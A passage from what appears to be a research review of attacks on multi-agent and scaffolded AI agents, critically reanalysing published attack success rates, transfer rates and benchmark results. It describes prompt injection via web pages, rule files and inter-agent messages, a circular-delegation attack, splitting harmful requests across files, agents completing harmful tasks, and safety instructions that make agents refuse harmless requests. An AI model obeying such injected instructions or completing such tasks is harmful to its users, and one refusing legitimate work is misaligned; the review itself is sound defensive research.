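| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
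| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 13 browser designs, GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% and Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. GPT-5.4 completed at most two of the 160 harmful coding tasks in any design. Hagag and colleagues attribute these low rates to stronger safety training, which lets a model recognise harm from partial information.

Completion rates understate the effect of a multi-agent setup on GPT-5.4. When its orchestrator gave a detailed plan to one executor in the browser, it completed only 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28% of them, compared with 3% when it worked as a single agent.

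GPT-5.4 also completed more of the 44 harmful desktop tasks than GPT-4o. When each ran as a single agent, GPT-5.4 completed five and GPT-4o completed two. With one executor, GPT-5.4 completed seven. Its greater ability probably explains part of the difference, since it completed 42% of the ordinary desktop tasks.

### Requests split across files

A user can also split a harmful request before any agent sees it. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* (2026) describes tests that spread a request over several files, which sub-agents sometimes read. The tests covered five models in 11 conditions, with five ways of splitting the request and two agent designs.

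DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 when sub-agents handled one kind of split, while Qwen3.6-Plus resisted in every condition. Gemma 4 31B complied more when a single agent read the pieces of the request, but scored close to zero with sub-agents. The multi-agent design therefore looked safer for Gemma, but this may be a capability failure in which the sub-agents couldn't put the request back together. Running harmless requests with the same splits would help settle this.

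### Trust in messages from other agents

Agents working for an honest user can also pass an attacker's instruction to each other. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether 18 models would run malicious software when the instruction came from a prompt, a retrieved document or another agent.

| Source of the instruction | Vulnerable models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
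| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

These figures are shares of models, not ASRs. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six malicious prompts on each model and counted it as vulnerable if it obeyed any of them. A model with a 20% chance of obeying each prompt would count as vulnerable about 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The counts therefore don't measure how much more often a model obeys another agent.

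The conclusion that models trust other agents more than documents depends mainly on three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted the instruction in a document but obeyed it when it came through another agent. Three changes in the same direction could easily be due to chance. However, the results for the most effective prompt on each route also support the conclusion. The best document prompt worked on 77.8% of models, while the best prompt sent through another agent worked on all of them.

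Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of trust between agents, but the agents' standing instructions changed along with the source of the message. The agent that received the message had been told that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which may have encouraged it to comply. A cleaner test would keep the standing instructions and the wording of the attack the same and change only the sender's label. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

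### Attacks that need a second agent

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that one agent can pass a malicious instruction to others, which then spread it further. Measuring such attacks requires more than one metric, because an attack can fail without ever reaching its target agent.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports how many tasks reach the malicious agent and the attack success rate (ASR) among those tasks. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks reach the agent and the attack succeeds in 15. The ASR is 50% among the tasks that reached the agent and 15% among all tasks. A topology that sends fewer tasks through the agent can lower the ASR among all tasks without changing the ASR among those that reach it, so a comparison of topologies needs both.

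*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single web agent with a team of seven agents, using the same user tasks, models, browser and tools. The attacker controlled only web content. Two of the three attacks tried to steal passwords or session data and could work on either design. Resistance depended mostly on the model, but for each attack, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent under at least one combination of model and settings.

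The third attack can work only on a team of agents. One web page leads an agent to delegate part of its task to another agent, and a second page leads that agent to hand it back. CrewAI, the framework behind both designs, cannot resolve the circular delegation and stops with an error. The attack succeeded in an average of 80% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 92% of runs. Adding safety instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only a little.

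GPT-5.4 was among the models that usually fell for this loop, although it almost never completed a harmful browser task in Hagag and colleagues' tests. Refusing openly harmful requests evidently doesn't protect a model against an attack made up of requests that look ordinary. The result also depends on CrewAI, because Malla and Siby counted the framework's error as a successful attack. A framework that detected circular delegation could block the attack whichever model it used.

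### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks on a system for analysing financial documents. In this system, an orchestrator managed five specialist agents that handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Each of the 14 attacks had 50 versions, and a version succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

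| Where the attack enters | Attacks | ASR with prompt safeguards only | ASR with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The most successful attack, at 48%, used a poisoned document, which would also threaten a single agent. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often than those through tool outputs. Paul and Nandy did not run a single agent for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether dividing the work among agents made the system more vulnerable.

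The rates before the added defences are probably higher than a typical model's, because Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates for each attack. Even if all three models had a true rate of 30%, the highest of their results from 50 attempts each would average about 35%.

The paper's four defences sign messages between agents, check their content, restrict each agent's tools and monitor for unusual communication. The paper reports that together they reduced the overall ASR from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the average of the table's success rates with defences in place, weighted by the number of attacks, is 3.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

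Signing alone reportedly cut the ASR for messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising, because a signature only proves who sent a message, and an agent that has obeyed a poisoned document can still sign its own messages. The content check wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, but the paper does not report how many legitimate tasks the system completed with the defences on. Attacks adapted to the defences might also succeed more often.

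### The cost of suspicion

Agents that distrust each other's messages may also refuse each other's reasonable requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this tradeoff in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They gave one agent an instruction meant to cause an explosion, then checked whether the agents carried it out. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions.

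One pair of defences added safety instructions to every agent. The other gave each agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. The passive version of each defence encouraged the agent to refuse, and the active version also encouraged it to act against the spread of the instruction. These are averages over five models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
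|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents less willing to accept harmless instructions. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active safety instructions raised the share of runs without an explosion from 80.6% to 100%, but lowered the acceptance of harmless instructions from 91.7% to 16.7%. The vaccines did not reduce acceptance on average. The security tax therefore depends on the defence used and is avoidable.

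The defences' effects also varied by model. Safety instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less secure, reducing its share of explosion-free runs from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive version and 66.7% with the active one. Each combination of model and defence was simulated 36 times, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The active vaccine's average improvement of 13 points is more reliable, with a simple interval of about 6 to 21 points.

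Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could accept them all and still work badly with other agents, so a better test would measure how much of its ordinary work the team completes. The study also lacks a single-agent comparison. Safety instructions might make a single agent just as likely to refuse odd requests from its user, in which case the loss of cooperation would not be specific to teams.

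### Are multi-agent systems less safe?

A multi-agent system can fail for reasons other than having several agents. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works and recommend repeating a test without the interaction between agents, where possible, to see whether the failure stays the same, weakens or disappears. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Paul and Nandy's poisoned documents exploit more than a weakness each agent would have alone. The delegation loop, however, cannot exist with only one agent.

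Hagag and colleagues have the necessary comparison for direct misuse, and conclude that multi-agent designs were more vulnerable in most cases. Their published tables allow 132 comparisons between a multi-agent design and a single agent with the same model and environment:

| Models | Multi-agent design completed more harmful tasks | Same number | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL, Llama 70B | 50 | 2 | 8 |
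| GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 27 | 13 |
| All six | 82 | 29 | 21 |

The three models in the first row largely account for this majority. For the other three, the multi-agent design was worse in fewer than half of the comparisons, and many of those differences amount to one or two tasks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that dividing work among specialists can greatly increase harmful task completion in models that refuse less reliably, and that the most dangerous topology depends on the task. It does not support a general rule that teams are less safe under direct misuse.

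Adding agents can make a system more or less safe, depending on how often attacks through the new routes succeed and on what the division of work prevents. For example, the division can keep the refund tool away from the agent that reads reviews. Yang, Xu and colleagues similarly note that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the agents' roles and what the system needs to protect.

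A small change to the browser test would help explain the largest effect. The tester could run the star with specialists as before, then again with the user's original request copied into every instruction. If the specialists refused much more often the second time, missing context would be an important cause, and developers could reduce the risk by passing the request along. If they still complied, the tester should next test the orchestrator's prompt by giving the orchestrator with specialists the same planning instructions as the one with a single executor.

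## Whether a safety score carries over to another architecture

A developer who tests several models in one harness and then deploys one of them in another assumes that some part of the results will carry over. The level carries over if each model's ASR stays about the same. The ranking carries over if the safest model remains the safest, even if the rates change. The pattern carries over if the attacks that worked best in the old harness also work best in the new one. If every rate doubled in the new harness, the developer would badly underestimate the risk but would still have picked the right model and prepared for the right attacks.

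### From chatbot to web agent

Most published safety scores measure a model answering questions on its own. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), Chiang, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, both as an ordinary chatbot and inside the web agent OpenHands. The chatbot refused all 30 times. The agent went ahead without refusing in 14 of 30 runs (reported as 46.6%) and completed the harmful task in ten. Those 14 runs must include at least five of the ten requests, so one or two unusual requests cannot explain the result.

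The team then added the agent's components to the chatbot in steps, and also changed two features of the full agent:

| Set-up | Refused outright | Never refused | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 0% | No browser |
| With the user's goal copied into the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | No browser |
| Also choosing browser actions one at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | No browser |
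| Also seeing web pages and its past actions (the full agent) | 53.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Full agent, without rewording the user's goal | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent, on real websites instead of mock-ups | 10.0% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

The total drop in refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but how much each component contributed is uncertain. Copying the goal into the system prompt changed only two of 30 runs. Adding web pages and past actions changed six, and a simple 95% interval for that step ranges from a 4-point rise in refusals to a 44-point fall. The components also seem to work in combination, since asking the chatbot to choose browser actions had no effect while the goal appeared only in the user's message.

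On real websites, the agent refused outright in only three of 30 runs but completed the harmful task in one, apparently because it struggled with the more complex pages. Changing only the websites therefore cut the completion rate to a tenth of what it had been, mostly because the agent was unable to finish the tasks. Completion rates also vary between browser harnesses. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of harmful browser tasks, although the tasks were different too.

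Chiang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared safety in text with safety in tool calls and found a gap in every model it tested, so the problem is not limited to GPT-4o.

### Attacking a model alone and inside an agent

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked the open model GPT-OSS-20B both on its own and inside a six-agent assistant for analysing shop sales. Their tool, AgentSeer, splits the log of an agent's run into separate model calls (29 here) so that a tester can attack each one in its original context.

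The team began with 38 harmful objectives that the model refused when asked plainly. A second model rewrote each request up to four times, and 15 of the 38 attacks (39.5%) succeeded against the model alone. The team then inserted those 15 prompts into each of the agent's calls. On average, they worked 57% of the time as a user's message, 42% as a message from the model and 40% as a tool result.

The 57% covers only the 15 prompts that had already worked on the model alone, so the rise from 39.5% to 57% does not show that the agent is more vulnerable. If the other 23 objectives count as failures, the attack success rate on the agent is about 22% of the original 38 objectives.

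Another of the paper's comparisons has the opposite bias. The team took 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed against the model alone and searched for new attacks inside the agent. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time in calls that involved a tool and 37% in the others. Wicaksono and colleagues call such weaknesses "agentic-only". But they selected objectives with a success rate of zero, so the rate could only rise, and they allowed five rounds of rewriting instead of four. Some of the objectives might also have succeeded against the model alone in a second search, because results varied by chance: successful prompts worked 50–80% less often when the team repeated them in the same context. A fair comparison would run new searches for all 38 objectives in both settings, with the same number of rounds.

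The differences between calls within the agent are more informative. The same 15 prompts succeeded 13% of the time in the most resistant call and 87% in the most vulnerable. Chance probably does not explain all of that spread, even with so few prompts. A single ASR for the whole agent would not show these differences.

A companion paper, also titled *Mind the Gap*, adds Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was the more vulnerable model on its own, with an ASR of 50.0% against 39.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. The order reversed inside the agent, where attack prompts sent as user messages had an ASR of 28% for Gemini and 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is weak evidence about rankings, because the 10-point gap between the standalone models could easily be chance with about 38 objectives per model, and the prompts used on the agent had already worked on the model alone. For both models, the ASR was 24% to 60% higher in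 relative terms in calls that involved tools.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

The largest test of whether safety scores carry over found little change on average. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models answering benchmark questions directly and through three simple harnesses, or scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model can reason and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question.
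- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers.

The four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether the model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones (XSTest/OR-Bench). Over 60,112 evaluations, the average score (higher is better) was 75.9% with direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

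Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use only if the whole 90% interval for the difference in scores lay within 2 percentage points of zero. Passing this test is stronger evidence of equivalence than failing to find a difference. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both passed. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct use (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

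The averages hide larger changes on individual benchmarks, shown here in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of these 12 differences pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent average is close to zero partly because a loss on BBQ cancels gains elsewhere. The BBQ loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with a critic. The models were slightly better at recognizing when the passage did not contain the answer, so the loss is not simply an increase in bias. The critic's instructions may have caused the drop. In a separate experiment, a strongly worded bias review lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2 to 22 points,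 while a neutral review with the same number of calls changed them by less than four points.

The gain for map-reduce on XSTest/OR-Bench is also ambiguous. Three quarters of the prompts are safe to answer, so a scaffold that makes models comply more readily can raise the score. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of safe prompts, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of unsafe prompts, down from 94.4%, which is a loss for anyone worried about direct misuse.

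Individual models moved even further. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
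| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

The models rank in the same order with direct use, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, all of which keep the question whole. Under map-reduce, which splits the question up, Opus falls from first to third and the gap between Llama 4 and the other models almost disappears.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce to 5.6 points. Some published figures for this study are older, such as the 62,808 evaluations in Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The October 2026 version excludes 2,696 faulty records, including 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model.

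### What the variance figures mean

Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. The ratio of these shares does not measure the scaffold's relative importance to safety, because the benchmark's share depends partly on how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Direct scores are 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. Using four equally difficult benchmarks instead would shrink the benchmark's share without changing what any scaffold does.

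The 0.5% is also a share of the variation between single yes-or-no outcomes, most of which comes from chance and from differences between questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attributed about 88% of the variation to the harness, but they used average scores, which remove most of that noise. If we count only the variation due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction in Gringras's data, the scaffold's share rises to about a fifth.

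Gringras also estimated how reliably a model's average score separates it from other models across scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to support approving a model based on one overall safety score.

### The missing answer options

Much of the loss under map-reduce comes from the format of the questions. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually leaves out the options when it splits a question. Suppose the question is which of two people at a job interview is forgetful, and one option is "not enough information". A call that receives only "Which person seems forgetful?" may pick someone. The final call receives the options again, but it also receives that earlier answer.

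Gringras traced this in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the inputs to the first worker call, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third. To measure the effect, Gringras put the options back into every worker call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
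|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, this change recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, about 60%. The missing options probably do not account for exactly 60% of the loss, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider them. Still, most of the loss disappeared without any change to the models' safety training or the division into steps.

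Two systems with nominally the same architecture can score very differently. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points. A map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular agent framework, lost only four points, and its workers were also given the original question.

Question format matters even without a scaffold. Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. The top-ranked model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

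When the question format stayed the same, a scaffold that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers performed almost the same as direct use. In multiple-choice form, both produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, the scaffold produced 837 and direct use produced 843.

### Why complete harnesses differ more

Gringras's average differences of less than a point are compatible with the 35-point spread between web harnesses in WebTrap Farm and the 42-point gap for GLM-5.2 between OpenClaw and Nanobot, because the studies measure different things. Gringras's benchmarks have no attacker who plants content, no untrusted web pages or emails, and no tools that can do harm, so they cannot measure how an architecture affects vulnerability to prompt injection.

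The scaffolds also changed little about what the model did. Of the 14,441 ReAct runs with complete records, only 3,517 included a tool call. The rest called the model once, as in direct use, but with somewhat different instructions. Complete harnesses differ in many more ways, including permissions, page filtering and stored files. Gringras notes that the ReAct result may not hold for agents that retrieve outside information.

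The web-agent study suggests that a safety score can change greatly even without hidden text from an attacker. GPT-4o refused openly harmful requests much less often once it could act in a browser, although the web pages contained no injections. Being able to act may therefore weaken refusals in a way that does not show up in tests with a question-answering scaffold, but ten requests to one model are too few to establish this.

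A direct test would be to run Gringras's three scaffolds on tasks with real tool use, with and without injected text in the tool results. If the explanation is right, the scaffolds should differ much more with the injections.

### Four models on three harnesses

HarnessRisk does include attacks. Ranking the four models that ran in all three of its harnesses, with 1 as the safest, gives:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
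|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% (1) | 26.8% (2) | 14.8% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% (2) | 37.3% (3) | 65.4% (3) |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% (3) | 12.6% (1) | 23.8% (2) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% (4) | 55.2% (4) | 65.6% (4) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. MiniMax and DeepSeek each move one place between OpenClaw and Nanobot, GLM moves two, and Kimi keeps the same rank. This gives Σd² = 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Hermes has a correlation of 0.8 with both OpenClaw and Nanobot.

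Four models are too few for these correlations to show much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.4 38% of the time (nine orders), at least 0.8 17% of the time (four orders), and a perfect correlation 4% of the time (one order). The OpenClaw and Hermes rankings also depend on near-ties. DeepSeek and GLM are 0.7 points apart in OpenClaw, and DeepSeek and Kimi are 0.2 points apart in Hermes, while these rates typically varied by 3 or 4 points between repeats. Swapping the nearly tied models could put individual correlations anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

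Kimi has the highest ASR in all three harnesses, though only narrowly in Hermes. If the rankings were unrelated, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of the same model having the highest ASR in all three. The evidence that the safest model changes is much clearer. GLM's ASR is 14 points lower than MiniMax's in Nanobot, but 23.5 points higher in OpenClaw and 9 points higher in Hermes. All three gaps are much larger than the variation between repeats.

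For someone choosing a model, how much a wrong choice raises the ASR is more useful than the correlation. A developer who tested in Nanobot would choose GLM, but GLM's ASR in OpenClaw is 54.7%, almost the same as the 55.2% expected from choosing among the four models at random. A developer who tested in OpenClaw would choose MiniMax, whose ASR in Nanobot is 26.8%. That is better than the average of 33.0% but more than twice GLM's rate.

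The pattern across attack types only partly carried over between harnesses. Bai and colleagues found that configuration was the main weak point in all three, but the other weak points differed. OpenClaw was also vulnerable when adding extensions and taking high-impact actions, while Nanobot was more vulnerable when storing information. A developer moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot could expect configuration to remain a weak point, but would have little reason to expect the storage problem from the OpenClaw results.

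## Whether an attack built for one agent works on another

A tester who has broken one agent can save the attacks that worked and replay them on the next agent, which is much cheaper than searching for new ones. The attack transfer rate is the share of a source agent's successful attacks that also succeed on a target agent:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both A and B / attacks that succeed on A

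It is easy to misread, because it depends on how vulnerable the target already was and on which attacks the tester kept. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on three invented agents, and 20 succeed on agent A:

| Attacks replayed | Succeed on agent B | Succeed on agent C |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) |
| The 20 that succeeded on A | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| The 5 that succeeded on A three times in a row | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) |

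B has a higher transfer rate than C for the 20 attacks, but only because most attacks work on B anyway. An attack that worked on A was no more likely than the average attack to work on B, but four times as likely to work on C. The lift measures this difference by dividing the transfer rate by the target's attack success rate over all the attacks. Keeping only the most reliable attacks makes C look more vulnerable than B, although C resists 90 of the 100 attacks.

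Most studies of attack transfer test different models in the same harness. Far fewer keep the model the same and change the harness, as a comparison of architectures requires.

### From one model to another

The largest set of results comes from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

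The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, succeeded 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a well-defended model. They caution that participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which may have raised the transfer rates.

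Many attacks failed when the team replayed them on the same model they had worked on before. On the Claude and GPT models, replayed attacks succeeded at least half of the time. A transfer rate of 50% could therefore mean that an attack works about as well on the new model as on the original model.

Success rates were also much higher in the replays than in the competition, because the team replayed only attacks that had already succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% in the replays, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those were among the 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus.

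Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models on the same 630 cases. Each case hid persuasive text and a fake button or link in a copy of a popular website, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked. The average transfer rates were:

| Source model | Successful attacks (of 630) | Average transfer to the other five models |
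|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on more robust models transfer better, but the difference in transfer rates between any two models comes from how many attacks worked on each. Seventy-one attacks worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 88.8% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 and 26.0% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attack that worked on either model was about 2.05 times as likely to work on the other as attacks were overall.

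A model that few attacks succeed against is not necessarily robust. Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it may have failed only because it could not carry them out. Even so, attacks on Llama transferred slightly better than attacks on Claude. An attacker can still expect most attacks that succeed against GPT-5 to work on the other five models.

GPT-5 and Claude had a lift of 4.4, so the models share real weaknesses. Part of this overlap probably comes from the fake buttons, which accounted for 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 on Claude.

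### Machine-optimised strings

People wrote the competition's attacks in ordinary language. A computer can also search for an attack string by repeatedly swapping small pieces of text to make the harmful response more likely, which produces a string that looks random. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes strings optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B and then tried on seven other models. The test used 20 combinations of user task and attack goal, and included only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Some strings were made for a single task, and others, called "universal", were made for many.

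| Target model | ASR, single-task strings | ASR, universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. Random-looking text may exploit the quirks of one model family, while readable persuasion works on a wider range of models. But the strings were also built on a weak model, which could explain the result instead. The competition's readable attacks on Qwen3 VL did just as badly against the strongest Claude models. Telling the two explanations apart would require building both kinds of attack on the same model and replaying them on the same targets.

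An attacker can also train a model to write new attacks instead of reusing fixed text. Yin and colleagues trained such attackers on software tasks. The attackers also worked on shopping and everyday tasks, on AgentDojo, and against some models not used in their training. A model that resists reused attack text may therefore still be vulnerable to new attacks written by a trained attacker.

### From one harness to another

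The competition measured attack success rates separately for agents that call tools (4.82%), use a computer through its screen (3.13%) and write code (2.51%). These rates don't show whether attacks transfer between settings, because each setting had its own scenarios and attack goals, and the replays compared models rather than settings. The one sign of transfer is a family of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single participant. It worked in 21 scenarios, and no setting had more than 18 scenarios, so it must have worked in at least two settings.

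Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, changed the harness and kept the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same. Their attack hides text in a rule file, a set of standing instructions that programmers often download and share. The text makes the agent replace a popular software package with the attacker's version. The team optimised the attack on the harness OpenHands and then used it unchanged on five others. The table summarises the ASRs for five packages:

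| Harness | Average ASR | Lowest and highest package |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (source) | 93.6% | 81.8–98.7% |
| Pi | 95.8% | 90.6–97.9% |
| Aider | 77.8% | 50.0–98.3% |
| Cline | 75.2% | 42.7–88.1% |
| Kilo Code | 68.6% | 18.3–92.3% |
| OpenCode | 60.3% | 15.9–84.8% |

The paper gives an average of 71.6% for the five new harnesses, but the 25 rates in its own table average 75.5%. The results for one package, NumPy, are also doubtful, because another table gives an ASR of 24.7% instead of 81.8% for what appears to be the same OpenHands test. Leaving NumPy out narrows the gap between Pi and OpenCode from 36 points to 26.

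Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the harnesses' system prompts and to how each harness arranges the rule file, the user's request and the code. They did not vary these features separately. They also did not run a new attack search on each harness, so OpenCode may be no safer than Pi against an attack designed for OpenCode.

These figures are ASRs for a replayed attack, not transfer rates, because they include tasks on which the attack may have failed in OpenHands. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, measured the transfer rate itself. They took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line, and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same model and task:

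| Model | Target harness | Transfer rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 35.7% (35 of 98) | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 28.0% (7 of 25) | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 18.9% (23 of 122) | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 21.2% (25 of 118) | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 16.0% (8 of 50) | 56.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 9.3% (4 of 43) | 46.5% |

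Overall, 102 of 456 attacks transferred (22.4%). This rate probably understates how well the attacks work in the new harnesses. Each attack had run only once in Mini-SWE-Agent, so some of the successes there were luck. GPT-4o-mini also completed few of the users' tasks in the new harnesses, which suggests that some attacks failed because the model wasn't capable of carrying them out.

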